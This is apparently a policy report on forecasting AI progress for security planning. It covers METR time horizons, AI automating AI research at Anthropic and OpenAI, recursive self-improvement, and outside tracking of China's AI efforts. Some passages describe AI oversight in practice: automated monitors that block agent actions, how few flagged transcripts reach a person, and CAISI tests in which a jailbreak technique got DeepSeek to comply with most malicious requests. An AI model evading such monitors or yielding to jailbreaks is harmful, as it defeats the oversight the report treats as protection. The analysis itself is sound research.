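GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace.

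Points on Epoch's scale have no direct security meaning. Epoch could have put GPT-5 at 1,000 instead of 150 without changing any comparison between models, and no score marks the level at which a model could disable a power grid. Two models with the same score could also differ greatly in hacking ability if one did better on cyber tasks and the other on mathematics. An official can at least picture an eight-hour time horizon as a day's work.

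Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At the index's pace of 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This matches METR's middle estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

The index is better suited to comparing countries or companies. If the best model a rival is known to have scores seven points below the frontier, the rival is about six months behind at the current rate of progress. That helps estimate lead time, provided the rival is not hiding a better model.

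### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose an analyst wants to know when AI will be able to do a software task that takes a person a month. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so the number of doublings still needed was:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

The wait is longer at an 80% success rate. METR's March analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, which leaves 7.2 doublings to go.

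| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the date by ten months to nearly two years. The starting point matters less, since using Opus 4.6's time horizon on private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes, makes the 50% dates two to five months later.

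Forecasts like these have already been wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was halfway there a month later. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when the horizon would reach one month was mid-2029, though they noted that the trend since 2024 would bring this forward to about 2027.

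The disagreement over doubling times matters little for an assessment that looks ten years ahead. Every date in the table falls before 2030. Even starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes on real work in October 2026, AI reaches the one-month horizon in about 2031 at the slowest of the three rates. An assessment written in 2026 should therefore plan for AI to be able to complete month-long software projects well before 2036, and treat a failure to get there as the outcome that needs explaining. Sarma and colleagues at RAND similarly advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios and, once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, to revise any plan that assumes slow progress.

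The trend does not justify extrapolating as far as 2036. Ten more years of doubling every 196 days would produce a horizon of about 2,400 years of human work, or about 13 billion years if it doubled every 89 days, and neither figure is meaningful. Long before then, the tasks would have to change in kind, because people who work on a project for months usually do so with colleagues. METR's tasks involve no collaboration, so METR cannot determine from them whether a model with a three-year horizon would need someone to manage its work.

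The growth rate may also change. Kwa and colleagues note that a general AI could in theory have an infinite horizon, so the doublings might eventually come faster and faster. According to METR, in a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, changing the assumptions about this effect alone moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. For weapon planners, that range runs from ten years before the 2038 aircraft enters service to twelve years after.

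A one-month horizon in software would also not mean that general AI had arrived, as Kwa and colleagues caution. This caution matters especially for the aircraft's designers, because flying in combat is more like driving than writing code. If the self-driving horizon kept doubling 0.6 times a year, the rate METR found, it would grow about 150-fold in the 12 years until delivery, while a software horizon doubling every 196 days would grow about five-million-fold. The designers could reasonably expect the aircraft to face cyberattacks by very capable AI from its first day in service, even if they don't know whether the aircraft will need a pilot.

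## How much AI research is done by AI

The trends that METR and Epoch measure could steepen if AI begins to speed up AI research, because each better model would help its developer build the next one sooner. Sarma and colleagues at RAND therefore say that the leading indicator "most relevant to rapid capability gains" is how much AI is accelerating AI research. Benchmark scores rise only after a model has improved, and outsiders usually learn of the improvement when the company releases the model. Changes in how the company does its research come earlier, but mostly only its staff can see them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies.

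People often call this process recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay the same.

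### Bottlenecks, steady gains or an explosion

The Decoder summarised three possible futures that Anthropic has sketched. In one, AI progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy or chips. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it has seen no slowdown so far, but a chip shortage would not slow progress until it began to limit research. Cunningham and colleagues take bottlenecks more seriously. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Even if AI produced ten times as many ideas, OpenAI would still need chips to test them.

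In the gradual view, AI makes researchers much more productive while people still direct the research. Anthropic believes it is on this path and suggests that companies of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or more.

The view that AI could bring rapid progress by improving itself goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because progress would still slow if good ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that one measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be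 able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

An acceleration could also be limited to certain tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks with easily checked results, such as software and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. Much of hacking is easy to check, because an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't. A government might therefore face AI that is suddenly much better at cyberattacks but still mediocre at running a supply chain.

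### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale of six automation levels (ALs), which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*, an article for Business Standard.

| Level | What AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From nothing up to limited help | Under 10% |
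| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from start to finish, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole job, with no person involved | None |

Anthropic published the 26% and a combined figure of more than 90% for AL3 and above, which together imply the other shares. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

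At AL4, where AI "leads" the work, a person still writes the prompt and supervises. An engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing and fix it, whereas at AL3 the engineer would divide up the job and direct each part. The boundary can be hard to draw. For example, language models did most of the drafting of Sarma and colleagues' RAND study, while people directed, checked and revised it. Raters might disagree about whether the models led that work or collaborated on it.

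According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including workplace chats on Slack. Such records probably miss some of the work people still do themselves, such as discussing over lunch which project to drop, so the index may overstate AI's share.

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so they are not an independent measure of its progress, and a newer model might rate the same task differently from an older one. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. An outside auditor could test the ratings fairly cheaply by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks from February and August.

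Even if the ratings are right, the rise from under 1% to 26% does not show how much more useful Claude became, because the index only counts tasks that reach a threshold. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all over it. The choice of threshold also affects when planners would be warned. RAND suggests that they revisit slow timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway to that mark if only AL4 counts as substantial automation, and far beyond it if AL3 also counts.

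The same publication shows how little of this work people can inspect. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one action in 47,000, which came to more than 21,000 over the month. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. For an analyst concerned about loss of control, these figures are at least as useful as the 26%.

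### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

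By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who leaves four agents running for a little over six hours adds 3.1 agent-workdays, even if none of their output is usable.

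The rate of human intervention is more informative. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. These tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and the figure excludes failed tasks. An AI classifier also judged which tasks had succeeded, so OpenAI's data have some of the same weakness as Anthropic's. The evidence supports the view that AI is a capable assistant that often needs help with a day's work, which arguably describes an intern, but it does not show that the assistant can be left alone for a week.

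OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Between January and August, agents did more of every type, from writing code to monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Measuring output can understate planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI says people still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue.

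Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not comparable. If Claude finished a task after one correction from its supervisor, Anthropic might rate the task AL4, while OpenAI would count the correction as an intervention. Naam's finding that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew slowly is another reason not to treat heavier use as proof that ability is improving rapidly.

### Share of work, speed of work and speed of progress

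Suppose one improvement to a model takes 100 days: 40 to write the code, 40 to wait for experiments to run, and 20 to decide what to try and to review the results. If AI then does the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes four days and the whole improvement takes 64.

In the example, AI does two-thirds of the work that people used to do (40 of 60 days) and codes ten times as fast, but the whole project is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 of its original 100 days. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If the extra code added ten days of review in the example, the project would be only 1.35 times as fast as it was before AI.

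Progress can be slower still because easy improvements run out. If each project in the example (without the extra review) also produced a 20% smaller improvement than before, the model would improve only 1.25 times as fast.

Figures for Anthropic are similarly smaller the more directly they measure actual progress, although they cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues collected the two figures on speed of work, and the figure on speed of progress comes from METR's assessment in late 2026.

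| What is measured | In the example | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work | Two-thirds | Claude leads 26% (August 2026) |
| Speed of work | 10 times, for coding | 8 times as much code merged per engineer per day (2024 to mid-2026); 4 times the productivity, by staff's own estimate (April 2026) |
| Speed of progress | 1.25 times | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 (October 2025 to October 2026) |

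Staff estimates deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. This objection matters to governments because a warning triggered only at AL5 could come after most of the acceleration has happened.

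### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A company could double its pace of progress once and then stay at the new pace. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each gain has to produce enough further gains. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers:

strength of the loop = (return to research) × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency)

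"Efficiency" here means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates on its own. If it is below 1, the loop still helps, but its effect fades.

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. For the last number they use about 6.5, from the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition is then:

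1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r > 0.15

Each extra point on Epoch's index would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude now makes them four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

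Cunningham and colleagues conclude, from what they call a rough calculation, that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet. That conclusion is easy to reverse. The published estimates they list for efficiency growth go up to tenfold a year, and using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%.

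Other corrections point the opposite way. The fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. A government should treat the result as unsettled and ask for the data needed to resolve it.

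A national security assessment should not wait for the acceleration to become obvious. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI's contribution to its own progress with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone sees faster progress, and this need not happen at any particular level of capability. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. The curve on METR's chart, whether steep or ordinary, is therefore only weak evidence about whether AI is driving its own improvement.

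### The gap between internal and released models

OpenAI was running experiments with Astra-class models by 20 July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. For at least six weeks, its researchers were working with a model that outsiders could not use. At a rate of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, models improve by nearly two points in six weeks. If progress inside the company doubled in speed, they would improve by about three and a half. The gap between the company's internal and public models can therefore grow even if it takes no longer to release them.

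Outside reviews can also fall behind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had already described a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, before METR published the review on 8 May.

An official who tracks only a company's best internal model could misjudge the pace of its research. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Total computing across the workloads OpenAI studied hardly changed, whereas someone watching only Astra would have reported a sharp slowdown in research.

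### What a government can obtain

Most of these data are public only because a company chose to publish them. Anthropic says it will keep publishing its measures, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. A government can read whatever is published, but the arrangement is voluntary, so the government has no right under it to the underlying records, and the company can end it.

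The law adds fairly little information about how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that several recent US state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and argues that such transparency is no longer enough. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI report on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office, not to national defence ministries. A description of risks can mention automated research without giving a figure that an analyst could track from month to month.

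Sarma and colleagues see a collective action problem, because a company that reports high automation on its own may attract regulators and alarm the public while its competitors stay quiet. They suggest that companies agree on common measures through either voluntary commitments or government-organised information-sharing. OpenAI goes further, saying the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward RSI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules.

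A standard report could start with the data that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to share, plus two items based on experience in 2026.

| Figure to report | What it would show | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Whether research is producing faster progress | Outside estimates, mostly from 3 to 10 times a year |
| Research spending on people, experiments and AI agents | Which input is the bottleneck | Partial estimates; nothing on the share spent on running AI agents |
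| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether AI contributes ideas as well as labour | No regular figure |
| Human interventions per task | How far agents can work alone | OpenAI's figures for 2026 |
| Time from first internal use to release | How far public tests lag behind | Occasional dates |

Some of this information would reveal trade secrets, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's late-2026 assessment suggest that companies would probably resist a public reporting rule. Confidential reports to a few officials would be more practical for a security assessment, though outside researchers could not check the officials' conclusions.

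Cunningham and colleagues propose a useful survey that would cost almost nothing. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If extra researchers alone would help a great deal, thousands of AI agents should too. If extra researchers would help very little without more chips, a government would learn more about the pace of AI research by counting chips than by counting agents.

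## Tracking China's progress from outside

American officials can ask OpenAI or Anthropic how much of its research AI does. They cannot expect an answer from a Chinese company, so they have to rely on scientific papers, official documents, job advertisements, released models and estimates of how many chips the company owns. The most detailed public attempt to track general AI in this way comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) tried to establish who in China was taking which steps toward general AI, and began building a system to alert analysts to changes.

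They started from a 2017 plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030 and gain a "first mover advantage". They argued that no democracy had a proper system for following such efforts through public sources. China had run such a system since 1958, aimed mainly at the United States, with a staff they put at 100,000.

### Three paths to general AI

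Hannas and colleagues define general AI as broadly capable software that works on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it matches human abilities. This is less demanding than most definitions of AGI. It suits their purpose because a foreign system could be dangerous without resembling a human mind. But the definition sets no clear threshold for when AI becomes general, so an analyst using it can report that China is doing more of the relevant research but not that general AI has arrived.

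They describe work at some 30 Chinese organisations, divided among three paths:

- **Machine learning** trains software on large amounts of data. The organisations on this path include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as well as the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which planned to employ a thousand researchers.
- **Brain-inspired AI** borrows ideas from biological brains or tries to copy them in detail. One facility near Shanghai uses cloned monkeys so that differences between individual animals do not confuse its results.
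- **Brain-computer interfaces** connect a person's brain to a machine, in the hope that the two together can do more than either alone.

No AI benchmark would detect progress on brain-computer interfaces, because the result would be a more capable person, not a program. That is a good reason to watch all three paths. But machine learning has produced the broadest systems so far, so a small team that divides its time equally among the three will spend most of it on research that has produced much less.

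### From a database to an alert

CSET's "watchboard" is a version of the indicator lists that intelligence agencies use for warning. It works in roughly five steps:

1. Researchers who read Chinese compile a starting list of organisations from about a dozen kinds of public source.
2. They add people, including Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors whose papers turn up in keyword searches of Chinese journals.
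3. They clean the data, mainly by working out which names refer to the same person or institution.
4. They load everything into a database that links people to organisations, so that an analyst can map who works with whom.
5. Software periodically searches the database, several large collections of papers, and the news for a list of 100 to 200 keywords. New matches produce alerts, which a person then reviews.

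Cleaning the data is difficult. An English-language journal may list BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, as "Zhu, S.", which could refer to many people. In a later CSET study, researchers could not match 30% of the first authors in English-language publications to their names in Chinese characters.

The keywords come partly from two lists of indicators. Some indicators would be informative, such as the "disappearance" of important researchers or of a whole line of research, which might mean that the work had become secret. Others, such as "algorithmic advances" and "increased budgets", occur almost every month. Hannas and colleagues did not specify how large a change in any indicator should alter an analyst's judgement, so most are still topics to follow rather than indicators in the strict sense.

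The keyword list also contains mistakes. It includes "relative strength index", a stock-trading measure that shares the initials RSI with recursive self-improvement. For "architecture search", the automated design of neural networks, it gives a Chinese term for the architecture of buildings. Hannas and colleagues call the lists a first attempt. These errors are easy to correct, but they show why a watchboard needs technical experts as well as linguists.

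### Xiamen and Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues report one success and one failure from their early monitoring. The success was Xiamen University, which ran an "artificial brain" project from 2008 to 2011 and then dropped off a well-known survey of AGI projects. When they searched again in 2021, they found a new AI institute, professors who discussed AGI, and 93 papers co-written with people at Tencent. They concluded that the university was returning to AGI research, if it had ever left, though they admit they found no "hot" programme there. Their findings are therefore evidence of Xiamen's interest in general AI, but not of any progress towards it.

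In May 2021 Wuhan opened an AI computing centre, and Huawei, a leading state research institute and a local development zone announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" there. Researchers at CSET missed both events, although they already had evidence that Wuhan was important. In 2020 they had excluded two grants to Wuhan scientists from a table of research funding because the grants were unusually large, totalling $13 million when the average grant in the table was less than $120,000. They were also surprised that Wuhan University ranked second in China for AI papers in 2020, even though it had ranked first in 2015.

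Analysts looking for surprises should not leave out extreme values, though doing so is sensible when estimating the size of a typical grant. A warning system should flag a grant nearly 90 times the average. Under a simple rule to investigate any grant more than ten times the average, analysts would have looked at Wuhan a year earlier.

### Reading 850 papers

In 2023 CSET published a follow-up that examined Chinese research more directly. The team searched in Chinese and English for papers on twelve topics that it considered steps toward general AI, such as memory, reasoning and learning from a few examples. It found about 500 papers from 2018 to 2022. It gave a paper two points if an expert thought it significant, and one point each for a good journal, an important funder, many citations and many downloads. For papers with at least three points, the team looked for other work by the same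 authors. After following several other leads, it had 850 papers.

CSET concluded that China is actively researching general AI, that the work involves many people and is concentrated in Beijing, and that foreign contributions help but do not drive it. The evidence that many people are involved is good, since the 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. The evidence on foreign help is also fairly strong, because only 66 of the papers listed an American affiliation, the most for any foreign country.

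CSET says that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70% of the total, but it got 587 by adding up each institution's papers, so a paper with authors from two of the five counts twice. Collaboration between institutions must be common, because the 370 Chinese institutions in the study averaged 3.9 papers each, which adds up to more than 1,400, while the total is only about 840. Beijing probably does lead, but the five institutions' true share could be well below 70%.

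The conclusion that China is working toward general AI is also less informative than it seems, because the team deliberately collected papers on steps toward general AI and excluded thousands of others on routine applications. The 850 papers it found show that the research exists, but not whether it is growing, how good it is, or how it compares with American research. CSET also acknowledges that countries do not publish their most sensitive work, that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert's choices, and that the method takes too much labour to continue without more money and automation.

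### Doubts about language models

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, asked whether Chinese scientists think language models can lead to general AI. They found 78 papers by searching for both subjects together, rejected 15 as off topic, and had an expert review the other 63. The expert highlighted 24 that address weaknesses such as poor reasoning and invented facts. The researchers also collected public statements, including one in which Zhu Songchun compared China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

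Some analysts conclude that the United States has bet too heavily on language models while China keeps other options open, which may give China an advantage. They compare this to China's early state investment in solar panels, a market it now dominates.

The study is good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists have doubts, but weaker evidence of where China's effort goes. A search for papers that discuss both general AI and language models tends to find people with opinions on the subject, and many engineers who build the models never write such papers. Some of the critics also build language models themselves. Tang Jie, who thinks that general AI will need contact with the physical world, founded the language-model company Zhipu. In the month the study came out, a Chinese language model did more to change foreign opinion of China's AI than any brain-inspired system had.

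### Would anyone have seen DeepSeek coming?

That model was R1, released in January 2025 by DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by people behind the hedge fund High-Flyer. R1 surprised investors and governments by coming close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. The main text of CSET's study that month does not name the company. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's own AI community, like analysts in Washington, had overlooked the company and rarely mentioned it before December 2024. A watchboard that counted news mentions would have shown very little.

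The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, published a few weeks after R1's release, lists signs that might have alerted observers to DeepSeek's progress. Its notes include enough figures to judge how useful some of those signs were.

| Sign | Date | How much it narrows the search |
|---|---|---|
| National "high-tech enterprise" status for a High-Flyer company | 2020 and 2023 | Very little: 8,463 companies in the same province received it in 2020 |
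| Hangzhou's label for innovative smaller companies | By early 2024 | Little: 1,273 other companies received it |
| Over 1 billion yuan ($137 million) spent on two computing clusters | By 2021 | Probably a great deal, for a hedge fund |
| A role in drafting a national data-security standard | 2023 | Somewhat: DeepSeek was one of 30 main drafters |

Being a high-tech enterprise was a weak clue, because the province had 8,463 of them. The computing clusters were a much better one, because hedge funds rarely buy that much hardware and then set up a company to pursue AGI. But the Jamestown Foundation already knew which company to look at when it chose these signs. A fair test would apply them to every Chinese AI company in 2023 and count how many others matched.

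CSET's method would probably not have given a usable warning. The 2022 list of machine-learning organisations consisted mainly of large technology companies, state laboratories and universities, and did not include High-Flyer. The 2023 study covered language models but did not focus on them. DeepSeek had been openly publishing models and technical papers since late 2023, and its paper on V3, the model that preceded R1, appeared on 26 December 2024. Anyone who read that paper closely would have had about a month's notice, but counting papers and matching keywords cannot show that one paper matters more than a thousand others.

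Unlike benchmarks, publication tracking can follow individual researchers and work that has not yet produced a model. For example, Yang Zhilin co-wrote a 2021 paper highlighted in the 2025 study, and later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A database that recorded where such researchers went next could have added his company to the list as soon as he founded it.

Documents can also show who is using a model. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found from military procurement records that the People's Liberation Army is adopting DeepSeek and other Chinese systems. Because military power depends heavily on adoption, such evidence may be more valuable for assessing it than another test score.

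### Does Beijing want AGI or applications?

How closely to watch China's research depends partly on what its leaders want. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that they are pursuing general AI while also spreading existing AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. He rejects the view that they are pragmatists who care mainly about the second goal. As evidence, he cites the 2017 plan, the founding of BIGAI in 2020, programmes for general AI in Beijing and Shanghai, and an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. He also argues that the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 made general AI part of national planning, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

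Part of the dispute is about translation. As the 2025 CSET study points out, the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, general AI or general-purpose AI. When Beijing's city government called in 2023 for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", it apparently already counted models like ChatGPT as general AI. An official who supports *tongyong rengong zhineng* may therefore want a machine that matches human abilities or only a good chatbot.

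This weakens some of Johnson's evidence. The passages he quotes from the AI+ plan concern software agents, scientific models and new kinds of company, and none of them contains the Chinese term for general AI. The industry ministry's instructions of June 2025, which he also cites, refer to "general large models" for use in manufacturing. Both documents fit an applications-first policy at least as well as they fit his reading. His evidence from the research institutes is stronger, because BIGAI's stated purpose is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people.

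Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts more weight on the economy. It describes the years from 2022 to early 2025 as a "Catch-Up Era" in which Beijing loosened restrictions on AI to encourage growth. DeepSeek's success then sped up adoption but raised doubts about whether China's AI strategy could pay for itself. If policy follows the economy this closely, analysts should expect support for expensive research to vary with economic conditions.

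The best evidence of the state's preference would be how China divides its scarce chips between training new models and running existing ones, but policy documents do not show this. A security assessment may not need to settle the question, because companies have aims of their own. DeepSeek says it exists to pursue AGI, and Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive calling AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Executives have commercial reasons to talk like this, but they also decide what their engineers build. The state's preference would matter more if it began to decide which companies got the chips.

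### Testing released models

A more direct way to measure Chinese AI is to test it. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone can run it on their own computers. An American laboratory can therefore examine these models more thoroughly than it could most American ones, without help from anyone in China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes Chinese open-weight models as now "unavoidable" in global competition.

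In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more. CAISI also tested the models' safeguards against misuse. When testers used a common technique for getting round them, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

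The performance gap suggests that the United States still had the better cyberweapon, while the 94% figure matters more for Mitre's "malicious mentor" problem. CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business, so its comparisons deserve an independent check. Other researchers can do one because the DeepSeek models are open.

CAISI has since evaluated newer Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and repeated tests like these let analysts estimate the lag in months. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the frontier, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks. Neither figure is strictly the gap between China and the United States, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. Both are still useful for planning, because a government that sees a dangerous ability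 in the best closed American model can expect that almost anyone will be able to download a model with a similar ability within about half a year.

A lag calculated from release dates also depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

true lag = measured lag − Chinese delay + American delay

Suppose the measured lag is four months, and that before release the Chinese company used its model privately for three months and the American company used its own for six weeks. The Chinese company was actually two and a half months behind. If it had instead released its model immediately, the same measured lag would mean it was five and a half months behind. Outsiders seldom know either delay, so an estimate of four months could easily be wrong by a month or two even if the testing was perfect.

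Outside analysts can test only the models that developers release. A Chinese laboratory could publish a good model and keep a better one, and the army could take an open model and train it further on secret data. Low scores on released models are therefore weak evidence that China has nothing stronger.

### Counting chips and data centres

A model is easier to hide than the equipment that trains it. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which in turn need buildings, electricity and cooling. Analysts can estimate a country's stock of chips from imports, domestic production and smuggling cases, or the size of a data centre from satellite images and its power supply. A site that draws 100 megawatts can run roughly 70,000 chips if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

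Such estimates are useful because chips limit what China can do. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that the Chinese government regards AI chipmaking as a fundamental capability in which China lags the United States. If China has far fewer advanced chips, it can train fewer large models at once and serve fewer users, however good its researchers are. If developers suddenly acquire many more chips, analysts might also have months of warning before the model trained on them appears.

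Published figures for DeepSeek's spending differ by a factor of more than 250. The company claimed to have trained its latest model for under $6 million on just over 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, while industry estimates cited by the Jamestown Foundation put its total investment in servers nearer $1.6 billion. The figures could both be right, because the first is for a single training run and the second covers all the equipment the company had bought. A reader who saw only the training cost would think that almost any company could catch up with the frontier, and one who saw only the server investment would miss any cost advantage DeepSeek had.

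A training run at the smaller figure, $6 million, could be hard to detect from outside. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, that buys three million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips can supply in about two months. By the power estimate above, those chips would need less than three megawatts, so they could run in a small data centre. Training could finish before a satellite analyst had any reason to look at the site.

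A chip count also doesn't show what the chips are used for. Huawei and Apple have both invested in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that is part of one of China's eight national data-centre hubs. From above, a data centre used to train a frontier model may look much like one used to store photographs. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet, which adds to the uncertainty.

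Estimates of what the chips can achieve also go out of date. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in two years a cluster one-ninth the size of today's largest could train a model as capable as the largest can train now. A government that sets its warning threshold at a fixed number of chips would therefore miss increasingly capable models each year.

### Can rivals see each other well enough for deterrence?

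The accuracy of these methods matters most if states plan to base threats against each other on the results. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival trying to gain a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project, perhaps with a cyberattack at first and with strikes on data centres if that failed. They argue that no state would try to gain such a lead, because every state would know this. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

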